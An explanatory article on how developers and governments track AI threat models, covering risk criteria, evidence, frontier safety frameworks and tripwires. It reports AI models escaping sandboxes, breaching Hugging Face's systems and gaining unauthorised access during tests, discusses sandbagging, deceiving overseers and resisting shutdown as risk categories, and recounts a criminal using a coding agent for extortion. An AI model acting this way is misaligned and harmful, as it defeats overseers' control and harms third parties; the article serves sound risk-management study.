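# Threat-model tracking for advanced AI

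## What threat-model tracking is

Threat-model tracking is the ongoing work of writing down how advanced AI could cause severe harm, choosing signs that would show the harm getting closer, watching those signs, and acting when they change. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. These models can write software, answer expert questions in science, and, when used as agents with access to tools, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them, government bodies, and independent research groups all do this tracking.

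"Threat-model tracking" describes a practice and is not a standard term. People who do this work usually treat it as part of risk management, threat intelligence or frontier safety policy. The tracking is important because a threat model written once goes out of date as AI models improve.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a given harm with AI, by which steps, against which target, and with what consequences. Its five parts are actor, capability, pathway, target and harm. A case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) shows all five. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and demand money to keep it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives a longer account of the case and says this happened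 within about a month.

| Part | Question | In the extortion case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm? | A criminal after money, apparently one person doing a gang's work |
| Capability | What does the AI system contribute? | Finding weak points in networks, breaking in, sorting the stolen data, drafting ransom notes |
| Pathway | By which steps does the harm come about? | Search for exposed systems, enter them, copy records, threaten to publish |
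| Target | Who or what suffers it? | Organisations with sensitive records, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies |
| Harm | With what consequences? | Private records in criminal hands, and ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |

The parts give people something to check. "AI will help hackers" has no target and no steps, so no observation could count for or against it. Spelling out the capability lets testers know which abilities to measure, and spelling out the pathway lets defenders look for the step at which to stop the attack. For example, this criminal skipped the encryption that ordinary ransomware relies on and threatened to publish the data instead, so a victim with perfect backups would still have faced the demand.

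An incident becomes a threat model when someone generalises it, for example to "a criminal with modest skills uses any capable coding agent against any organisation with poorly secured remote access". The debatable part of this model is the actor. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. If that is right, more people could now fill the actor's role, even though the targets and the attack steps are old.

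Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) asks similar questions about misuse: what capabilities the AI system has, what kinds of threat actor might be involved, what they would do with those capabilities, and how much damage to expect. The developer can use the answers to identify which capabilities it can measure as a proxy for real-world danger.

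### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and risk

The words "threat", "vulnerability", "hazard" and "risk" overlap in both ordinary speech and their formal definitions. The security textbook *Risk Centric Threat Modeling* follows NIST, the US standards agency, in defining a threat as a circumstance or event that could do harm. Security specialists mostly use the word when somebody intends the harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that such a person can exploit. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

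In the extortion case, the criminal's campaign was the threat, and a badly secured remote-access server was a vulnerability. The agent's readiness to accept a cover story was another vulnerability, since it believed the criminal's claim that the work was authorised security testing. The agent's skill at breaking into networks was the hazard. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes model capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. A company can use the same skill to test its own defences, for example. Chin then traces a chain from hazard to event to consequence. For weapons of mass harm, the chain runs from a model with the relevant knowledge, through the release of a harmful agent such as a pathogen, to mass injury and death. A test showing that a model has this knowledge identifies a hazard, but the risk also depends on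 the rest of the chain.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction, based on whether the user or the AI is the adversary, because the defences differ. A developer can ban a malicious user or restrict a model to vetted customers, but neither measure helps much if the model itself is the problem. The developer then needs better oversight in training and close monitoring of the model's behaviour. The two threats can also combine, as in one of their examples, where an AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

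Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The broader definition is more useful for tracking because it also includes earlier episodes that people can still study and correct.

Some harm fits neither heading. Shah and colleagues set aside honest mistakes, such as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line it doesn't know needs repair. They also set aside harms that arise from interactions among many parties, with no single party at fault.

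Chin reasonably objects that the term "threat model" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack, and prefers to speak of modelling risk pathways. The AI-safety community has long used the term more loosely. *Threat Models*, an entry by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn on the forum LessWrong, describes a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk" plays out, which easily covers loss of control. The looser use is workable as long as the actor can be an AI system, because a template that required a human actor would lead users to overlook dangers that nobody intends.

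### Origins in software security and intelligence warning

Threat modelling comes from software security. NIST's *threat modeling* glossary entry defines it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of something, such as a piece of data or a computer system. Practitioners commonly start by asking what they are building, what could go wrong, how they will respond, and whether the response was good enough. These four questions appear under *What is threat modeling?* in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen specialists. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, says the questions organise most modern work in the field, though Shostack is one of the fifteen. The Manifesto also lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" among its values, and this is the idea behind tracking.

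IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* applied the approach to frontier AI, the most capable models. The think tank proposed compiling threat actors' methods from real-world evidence and from what research suggests is possible. A software team normally protects its own system, and Microsoft still advises teams that secure AI systems to start with their assets before considering attacks. But when an extortionist uses a model, the assets at risk belong to third parties, so Anthropic can ban the account but cannot repair, for example, a hospital's remote-access server.

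The other source is warning, the branch of intelligence work that tries to tell a government that an attack is coming. From about 1948, American agencies listed steps that the Soviet Union would or might take before going to war. Analysts called each expected step an indicator and each report of it happening an indication, to separate what they expected from what they had seen. In AI work, an indicator is something observable whose change makes a threat model more or less likely to come true.

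Warning analysts learned that a correct judgement can be useless if nobody acts on it. American forces in Korea detected Chinese troops in late October 1950, and by mid-November an interagency committee had given substantial warning that China might intervene on a large scale. Nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences, and the Chinese offensive of 26 November brought the American and allied forces close to disaster. Waiting for certainty is a related failure. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which studies Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, argues against plans that depend on a sign nobody could misread. Its author had watched a roomful of officers argue for more than ninety minutes about what such a sign would be.

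The same analysts debated whether to assess what an adversary can do or what it intends to do. Military capability is often good evidence of intent, because states seldom pay for a huge build-up of forces without expecting to use it. That inference fails for AI because a developer that trains a model to write better software may also make it better at finding software flaws, for every user at once. The improvement is not evidence that anyone intends to attack. People who track AI threats therefore need separate evidence about ability and about conduct.

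### Capability evidence and activity evidence

Capability evidence comes from tests of what models can do. Activity evidence is about what threat actors and AI systems actually do, and it comes from investigations and incidents.

Testers have three main methods for assessing weapons and hacking risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They run automated tests, ask experts to draw dangerous help out of the model (red-teaming), or compare people who have the model with people who do not (an uplift trial). Each method makes its own assumptions about the threat actor, which limit the conclusions its results can support. For example, LAB-Bench is an automated test with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. It is broad and repeatable, but it does not capture how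 a person trying to misuse a model would go back and forth with it over many attempts.

Test results from before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or its risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate a model's ability, since models can inflate a multiple-choice score through shortcuts. Tests can also understate it, since models can perform below their ability and increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A determined criminal may also work much harder than the testers did to get results from the model.

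How likely an attack is depends partly on factors outside the model. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of ability alone misjudge the risk of fraud because they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale. A test of network intrusion could have measured much of what Claude Code did for the extortionist, but it could not have shown that somebody would put the steps together against 17 organisations in a month.

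Activity evidence is valuable because it records events that actually happened. It is a much weaker guide to how often such events happen, because investigators find only what they can see, and a developer can't monitor people who run its open-weight model on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks.

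A case also lacks a comparison. Anthropic may well be right that one operator matched a team, but no second criminal attempted the same campaign without Claude. Incidents that AI systems cause have the same weakness. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, with the caution that these were not a controlled comparison.

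Activity evidence would also come too late to prevent the worst harms. Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait until they observe severe harm to decide how to prevent it. The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is weak evidence about whether a model could help cause one.

Each kind of evidence is a check on the other. If tests show an ability and investigators find nobody abusing it, perhaps no one has tried, or the investigators have looked in the wrong place. If investigators catch criminals using a model for something that testers had judged it unable to do, the testers need to find out what they missed.

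### The working cycle and who does the work

Threat-model tracking is a cycle. People choose which harms deserve sustained attention, write a threat model for each, and pick indicators. They measure these by testing models and investigating how people use them, then decide whether the results call for action. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies for this step by December 2025. These policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. Next, people share what they found with others who could face the same threat, and they revise the threat model and the safeguards. After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, developed an automated detector for that kind of activity, and gave technical details of the attack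 to the authorities. The steps can also happen out of order. An investigator may discover by chance a form of misuse that nobody had chosen to track, and the cycle then starts from that evidence.

Developers, governments and independent evaluators each have different information about threats. Developers know how their models did in internal tests, what went wrong in training, and how customers use their services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* team, for example, finds cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, but it can't monitor a rival's customers in the same way. Governments can draw on secret intelligence, police work and victims' reports, but they lack much of the information developers hold, and developers have limited ways to pass it on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries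 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Independent evaluators can compare models from several developers and may notice what insiders overlook, though they often depend on those developers for access. Investigators sometimes combine information from several sources. For example, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, in a scheme that predates such models and that the FBI has reported on. Anthropic found accounts belonging to the operation by following up public reporting, and found more through private exchanges with other investigators.

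## Choosing which risks to track

No developer can run the full tracking cycle for every imaginable harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company prepares for severe harm from its models, illustrates how much work one tracked category takes. Staff write a threat model and keep it current. They also build automated tests and run them before each major release. Specialists may have to check the results, sometimes with biology laboratory experiments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must also build safeguards and document how well they work.

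Tracking a risk can take a lot of computing power and delay work. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work. A significant number of Astra workloads also stayed on hold until they could meet stricter security rules.

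A risk left off the list may still fall under a company's usage rules or come up in a misuse investigation, but no test result obliges the company to hold back a model because of it. A mistake in selection affects the rest of the cycle because testers do not look for the ability behind the omitted risk, and nobody plans what to do if that ability appears.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes an area a tracked category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew these five criteria partly from a framework that Meta had published.

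A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The risk that a novice will build a known biological weapon with a model's help meets this criterion. OpenAI divides that work into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests its models on each. The risk that a very capable model will find a way no human has thought of to kill thousands of people would not meet it, because nobody can write down the steps.

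A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. Cyberattacks meet this criterion because testers can set up a well-defended system and see whether the model breaks in. Nuclear weapons appear not to meet it, because governments classify the expertise needed to make a working weapon, and OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

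OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An engineered epidemic could cause that much harm, but the extortion campaign that a criminal ran with Claude Code falls far below the threshold. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of $100 billion. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity because its criterion requires only one plausible threat model in the area that reaches the threshold, and an attack on military or industrial systems might reach it.

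Net new is the least obvious of the five criteria. OpenAI counts a harm as net new if, without frontier AI, the same actor could not cause it on the same scale and at the same cost using the tools available in, for example, 2021. Biological and chemical weapons can therefore qualify, even though states made them long before language models existed. A novice making a known pathogen into a weapon would be net new, but a state laboratory making a nerve agent it could already make in 2021 would not.

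The fixed date matters because if developers compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release would seem to add only a little, and a series of releases could pass a dangerous level without any of them counting as new. Other developers fix their baselines too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons.

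Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred. OpenAI considers AI self-improvement potentially irremediable because AI abilities could accelerate quickly and in ways that are hard to follow. A gradual loss of jobs to AI would probably fail this test even if it cost hundreds of billions of dollars, since governments would have years to respond. The criterion suits a process that relies mainly on holding models back, because doing so is most valuable when nobody can repair the damage later.

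A risk must meet all five criteria, so failing one keeps it off the list, however dangerous it looks on the other four. Some cases still require judgment. OpenAI applies the criteria through what it calls a holistic assessment, and people can disagree about whether a test "closely" tracks a harm or whether a remedy is "feasible".

### Tracked Categories and Research Categories

In April 2025 OpenAI named three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company has a threat model and capability thresholds for each, and must prepare safeguards. It also created Research Categories for areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. For these, it promises to develop threat models, work on better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

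| Research Category | What it covers | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also highly capable in a tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way to bring out the full ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
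| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone to create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

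Some areas are in this group because they lack a mature threat model or a rigorous test. Others cause no severe harm directly but could weaken the defences against a tracked risk. Sandbagging is the clearest example of the second kind, because a model that hides its skill in biology makes the biology tests worthless.

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked "model autonomy" as one category. In 2025 the company split it into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. The same revision moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research categories.

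The choice of category also determines which safeguards a model gets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only main category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful ends). A model could therefore reach the first threshold for biology or self-improvement without triggering these safeguards, so whether they are applied when needed depends heavily on how well OpenAI has set the cybersecurity threshold.

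### How the lists compare

The table compares three developers' current lists with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

| Area | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | EU Code of Practice |
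|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, within CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No separate threshold | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, within CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, as self-improvement | Yes, as automated R&D | Yes, as machine-learning R&D | Part of loss of control |
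| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Research only, in several categories | Yes, for AI systems in high-stakes settings | Yes, through a threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | No separate threshold | Yes, but exploratory | Yes |

OpenAI's column is due to change. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It cited Astra and a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite, but the announcement did not name any category that OpenAI would add or drop. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

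The lists overlap most on chemical and biological weapons, and all three developers have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's column is more surprising, given that the company's own investigators caught the extortionist. Anthropic probably left it out because its policy is for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks would fall far short of that definition of catastrophe, which sets a much higher bar than OpenAI's thousands of deaths.

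Google's "tracked capability levels" differ from OpenAI's Tracked Categories, despite the similar names. Google added them to its framework in April 2026 to catch significant harms that are less severe than those covered by its existing "critical capability levels". It has set one tracked level for CBRN and one for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

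Listing a risk also commits the companies to different things. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy made a comparable promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It does analyze listed risks in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. These reports must also state the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models, so outsiders can check the selection as well as the results.

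The Code of Practice leaves developers less choice, because its four risks apply even if a company's own criteria would exclude them. OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers all four. It serves as both the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the Code and the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. Its severity bar includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* requires far greater harm than this. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless calls the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it still applies its own criteria there. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy, so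 a gap in its column does not mean that the company ignores the subject.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy, and OpenAI committed to building and improving tests across these categories. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework without making it a Research Category.

The company's main reason was severity, since it had limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and judged that persuasion did not fit. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited as examples its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the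 category: rules of conduct for its models, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Five months later, Google instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. A representative of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, mentioned a new suite of tests that includes human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

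Google's tests weaken any claim that nobody can measure persuasion, but they don't show that it meets OpenAI's criterion, which requires a test to track the severe harm closely. A study can establish that people changed their minds after talking to a model, which is many steps away from thousands of deaths. Google calls its own threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. It also expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other risks and thinks society can defend itself, which suggests that the risk might also fail OpenAI's fifth criterion.

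The better argument against OpenAI is that its replacement measures cannot do everything a threshold does. A ban on political campaigning restrains only users who obey it or get caught, and it gives no information about how persuasive the next model will be. Without a threshold, the framework also would not require OpenAI to delay a release, however persuasive the model was.

Persuasion can also contribute to harms that OpenAI does track. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", which trick people into giving up access or information, and its definition of undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI made sandbagging a Research Category even though its harm is indirect, and the same reasoning would support a Research Category for persuasion. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities. But the Safety Advisory Group,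 the internal body that oversees the framework, is due to receive periodic reviews of every Research Category, and these no longer include persuasion.

The subject returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes influence operations and election interference in that category. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but sets no tiers or threshold for manipulation. It also does not yet estimate the severity or probability of this harm, though it does so for the others. It maintains that monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand.

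OpenAI has a point, because the damage from an influence operation depends on how many accounts the operators run, whom they reach and what else those people read, and a test before release can measure little of that. This is a good reason not to set a firm threshold yet, but it doesn't justify leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, which exist for areas where the threat models and tests need more work.

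### Does "measurable" exclude the wrong risks?

The obvious objection to the measurability criterion is that being hard to test does not make a harm less dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for this. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity" than radiological ones, but it tracks neither. The criterion may also discourage companies from developing tests, because a company that never invests in measuring a risk can truthfully report that it has no good measure.

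Dangers that nobody has identified are even harder to fit into OpenAI's criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, defends treating "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of threat. Such a category is meant to cover dangers before anyone has identified them, but the first two criteria require a danger to be identified first, because a company has to know the pathway before it can choose a test.

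One argument for tracking only testable risks is that a threshold can't trigger action if no test can detect when it has been crossed. A company that tracked every grave risk would not know when to act on most of them. It can instead keep the untestable risks in a research category and start tracking them once the tests are good enough.

How good this answer is depends on what OpenAI does about risks in the research category. Some of its responses have real consequences, such as assuming the worst about a model that may be sandbagging. Its models also refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons, and the company tests how reliably they do so. But the framework calls these responses "potential", and it sets no date by which OpenAI must promote a research category or explain why it has not, so a risk could stay there for years.

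A risk could also materialise before its tests are ready, as the Hugging Face breach suggests. Axios places the breach among incidents in which models escaped safeguards and sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test them. That behaviour looks much like "undermining safeguards", which was only a Research Category. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. After the breach, it concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework. A tracked category might not have prevented the breach, particularly since cybersecurity was also relevant and already tracked.

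Developers have set thresholds without precise tests, mostly by shifting the burden of proof. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness applies once the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed its thresholds, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also describes provisional tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI's main framework mostly treats as a research topic.

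These methods have drawbacks. A rule based on what a company cannot rule out may require expensive safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. A standard based on argument depends on who judges the argument, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Even so, these methods are better than leaving a severe risk without any threshold. Developers can reasonably choose how to track a risk based on how measurable it is, but difficulty of measurement is a weak reason not to track it at all.

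Secrecy is the main obstacle to testing whether a model could help a nuclear weapons programme, and a developer cannot remove it by investing in research. The people qualified to judge the model's answers mostly work for governments or under their supervision. OpenAI plans to consult US national security officials on how to assess these risks.

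## Writing a threat model that can be measured

Measuring a category such as "cybersecurity" requires first narrowing it to a specific actor, target and series of steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it on cyberattacks and hope it will also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

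### From a worry to a series of steps

A threat model should state the actor's skills, money and time. If the worry is that AI will help criminals extort money from small companies, "criminals" could mean a lone amateur or a professional gang, and the same AI model might transform the amateur's work but barely affect the gang's. Murray and colleagues describe actors using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. They then pair actors with targets and types of attack. Their example lists give 560 combinations, from which they drop the unrealistic ones and keep attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. This makes the work manageable but favours familiar attacks, so an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars would probably be left out.

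The next part of the threat model is a list of steps, and the table shows a possible one for a gang that extorts small companies. The percentages are illustrative. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Main obstacle | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 25% | Finding a weakness that the company has left open | How often an AI agent gets into realistic test networks |
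| Reach the important systems | 50% | Moving between machines unnoticed | How far an agent gets through a test network with many stages |
| Copy or lock the data | 80% | Finishing before someone notices | Low priority, because gangs usually manage this already |
| Force a loss | 50% | Backups, and victims who refuse to pay | Share of victims who pay or have to close for a time |

Multiplying the four chances gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. Getting in is the bottleneck, because three quarters of attempts fail there, so moderate AI help with that step would matter more here than perfect help with copying the data. Raising the chance of getting in from 25% to 40% would raise the overall chance to 8%, while making copying certain would raise it only to 6.25%.

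A step belongs in the multiplication only if the attack fails without it. If the gang has alternative ways to complete a step, the chance of completing it is the chance that at least one of them works. Suppose phishing works 15% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 12% of the time. If the gang can try both and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.85 × 0.88), or about 25%. A modeller who listed only phishing would underestimate that chance.

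Bottlenecks can also be defined by the resources a step takes. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's resources. The two approaches can identify different bottlenecks. If a gang nearly always succeeds at a step that takes weeks of work, automating it would hardly change the chance of success but would leave the gang time for more attacks.

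Splitting an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to match with a test, but it also requires the modeller to specify methods, and real attackers may use different ones. Experts who estimate narrow steps may each have a different attack in mind, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

Biological threat models have a similar structure with different obstacles. Some steps mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment or laboratory skill learned by practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that even very large gains on the informational steps may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard. Existing tests disproportionately measure the informational steps, so a high score is weak evidence that a novice could complete all the steps.

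The attack is also only part of the pathway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, and an initial harm leads to wider damage. In one of its examples, a criminal uses AI to write phishing messages, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. The manufacturer could train its staff to spot phishing or plant false documents among the real ones, and either measure would lower the expected damage without changing the AI model. A threat model that covers only the AI system's abilities would leave out both measures.

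### Choosing indicators

Murray and colleagues use a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as an indicator only if it meets three conditions. Leading models must still score well below the maximum, other researchers must accept it as a sound measure, and its tasks must resemble the relevant step in the threat model.

Benchmarks can quickly stop meeting the first requirement. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, was a reasonable choice in late 2025, when Murray and colleagues put the best model's score at 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out because the top score was about 93%. Within a year, a threat model that relied on Cybench alone could no longer have measured further progress.

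Some steps have no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues found none for social engineering, so they used hacking benchmarks as a rough substitute. The modeller should at least record the gap, or a reader may assume someone has measured the step.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

A list of steps shows where AI would have to help, but not whether it does. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides that question into three stages: whether an AI system X can do a malicious use Y at all (plausibility), how well it does Y (performance), and whether people use it for Y in practice (observed use).

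Someone first has to think of Y, a step that Goldstein and Sastry call stage 0. They suggest asking experts, studying misuse of earlier technologies and reviewing existing lists of risks. The framework can't help with a use that nobody has thought of. In their example, if nobody asks whether an AI system with a synthetic voice could break into air traffic control radio and cause crashes, nobody will test whether pilots would be fooled.

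**Plausibility.** One success is enough at this stage, and testers can often use a harmless task instead of the harmful one. A model that can design new harmless chemicals, for example, may be able to design harmful ones. The usual method is red-teaming, which developers can do before release. A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or an extra tool. Goldstein and Sastry cite a finding that adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results. They suggest a safety margin, treating a model that comes close to doing Y as able to do it.

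**Performance.** A system that completes a task once may still be too unreliable or expensive for a criminal to use. Testers therefore measure quality, cost and ease of use with benchmarks and experiments. In one experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could fake public opinion this way.

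Testers also have to compare the system with the tools people already have. In 2023, MIT students questioned chatbots about dangerous pathogens in an exercise that drew policymakers' attention, but it did not test whether the chatbots were any better than a search engine. Ethics also limits this stage, since researchers cannot give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see how well it performs.

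When investigators study observed use, they look at what an AI model is used for, who uses it and how often. Suppose that testers expect terrorists to ask a model how to make a chemical weapon. If investigators instead find terrorists using it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack, or a state with little expertise in chemistry asking the questions, the threat model would have to be rewritten. One question from one person would also mean something very different from repeated questions by dozens of groups.

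Expectations about misuse have been wrong before. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Observed use can also mislead, because the cases investigators miss may differ from those they find, and criminals who ignored one AI model may adopt the next.

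The stages fit the parts of a threat model fairly well. Plausibility tests show whether AI can help with a step, performance tests show how far it might raise the chance of success or lower the cost, and observed use is evidence of how many actors try and how often. The framework leaves open how much evidence should make a developer act.

### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, addresses that gap. Karnofsky's "tripwire" is much like a capability threshold. A good tripwire meets five criteria:

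- It is connected to a plausible threat model.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix would do, the developer can simply apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
- Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion, or both.
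- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories also require a plausible, severe and measurable risk. The criterion about difficult safeguards is new, and it makes sense because a tripwire is meant to get slow, expensive work started in time. Karnofsky also asks whether the damage would stay high after people reacted. A model that is good at fraud might fail this test, because banks could improve their detection after early cases, before the losses grew very large.

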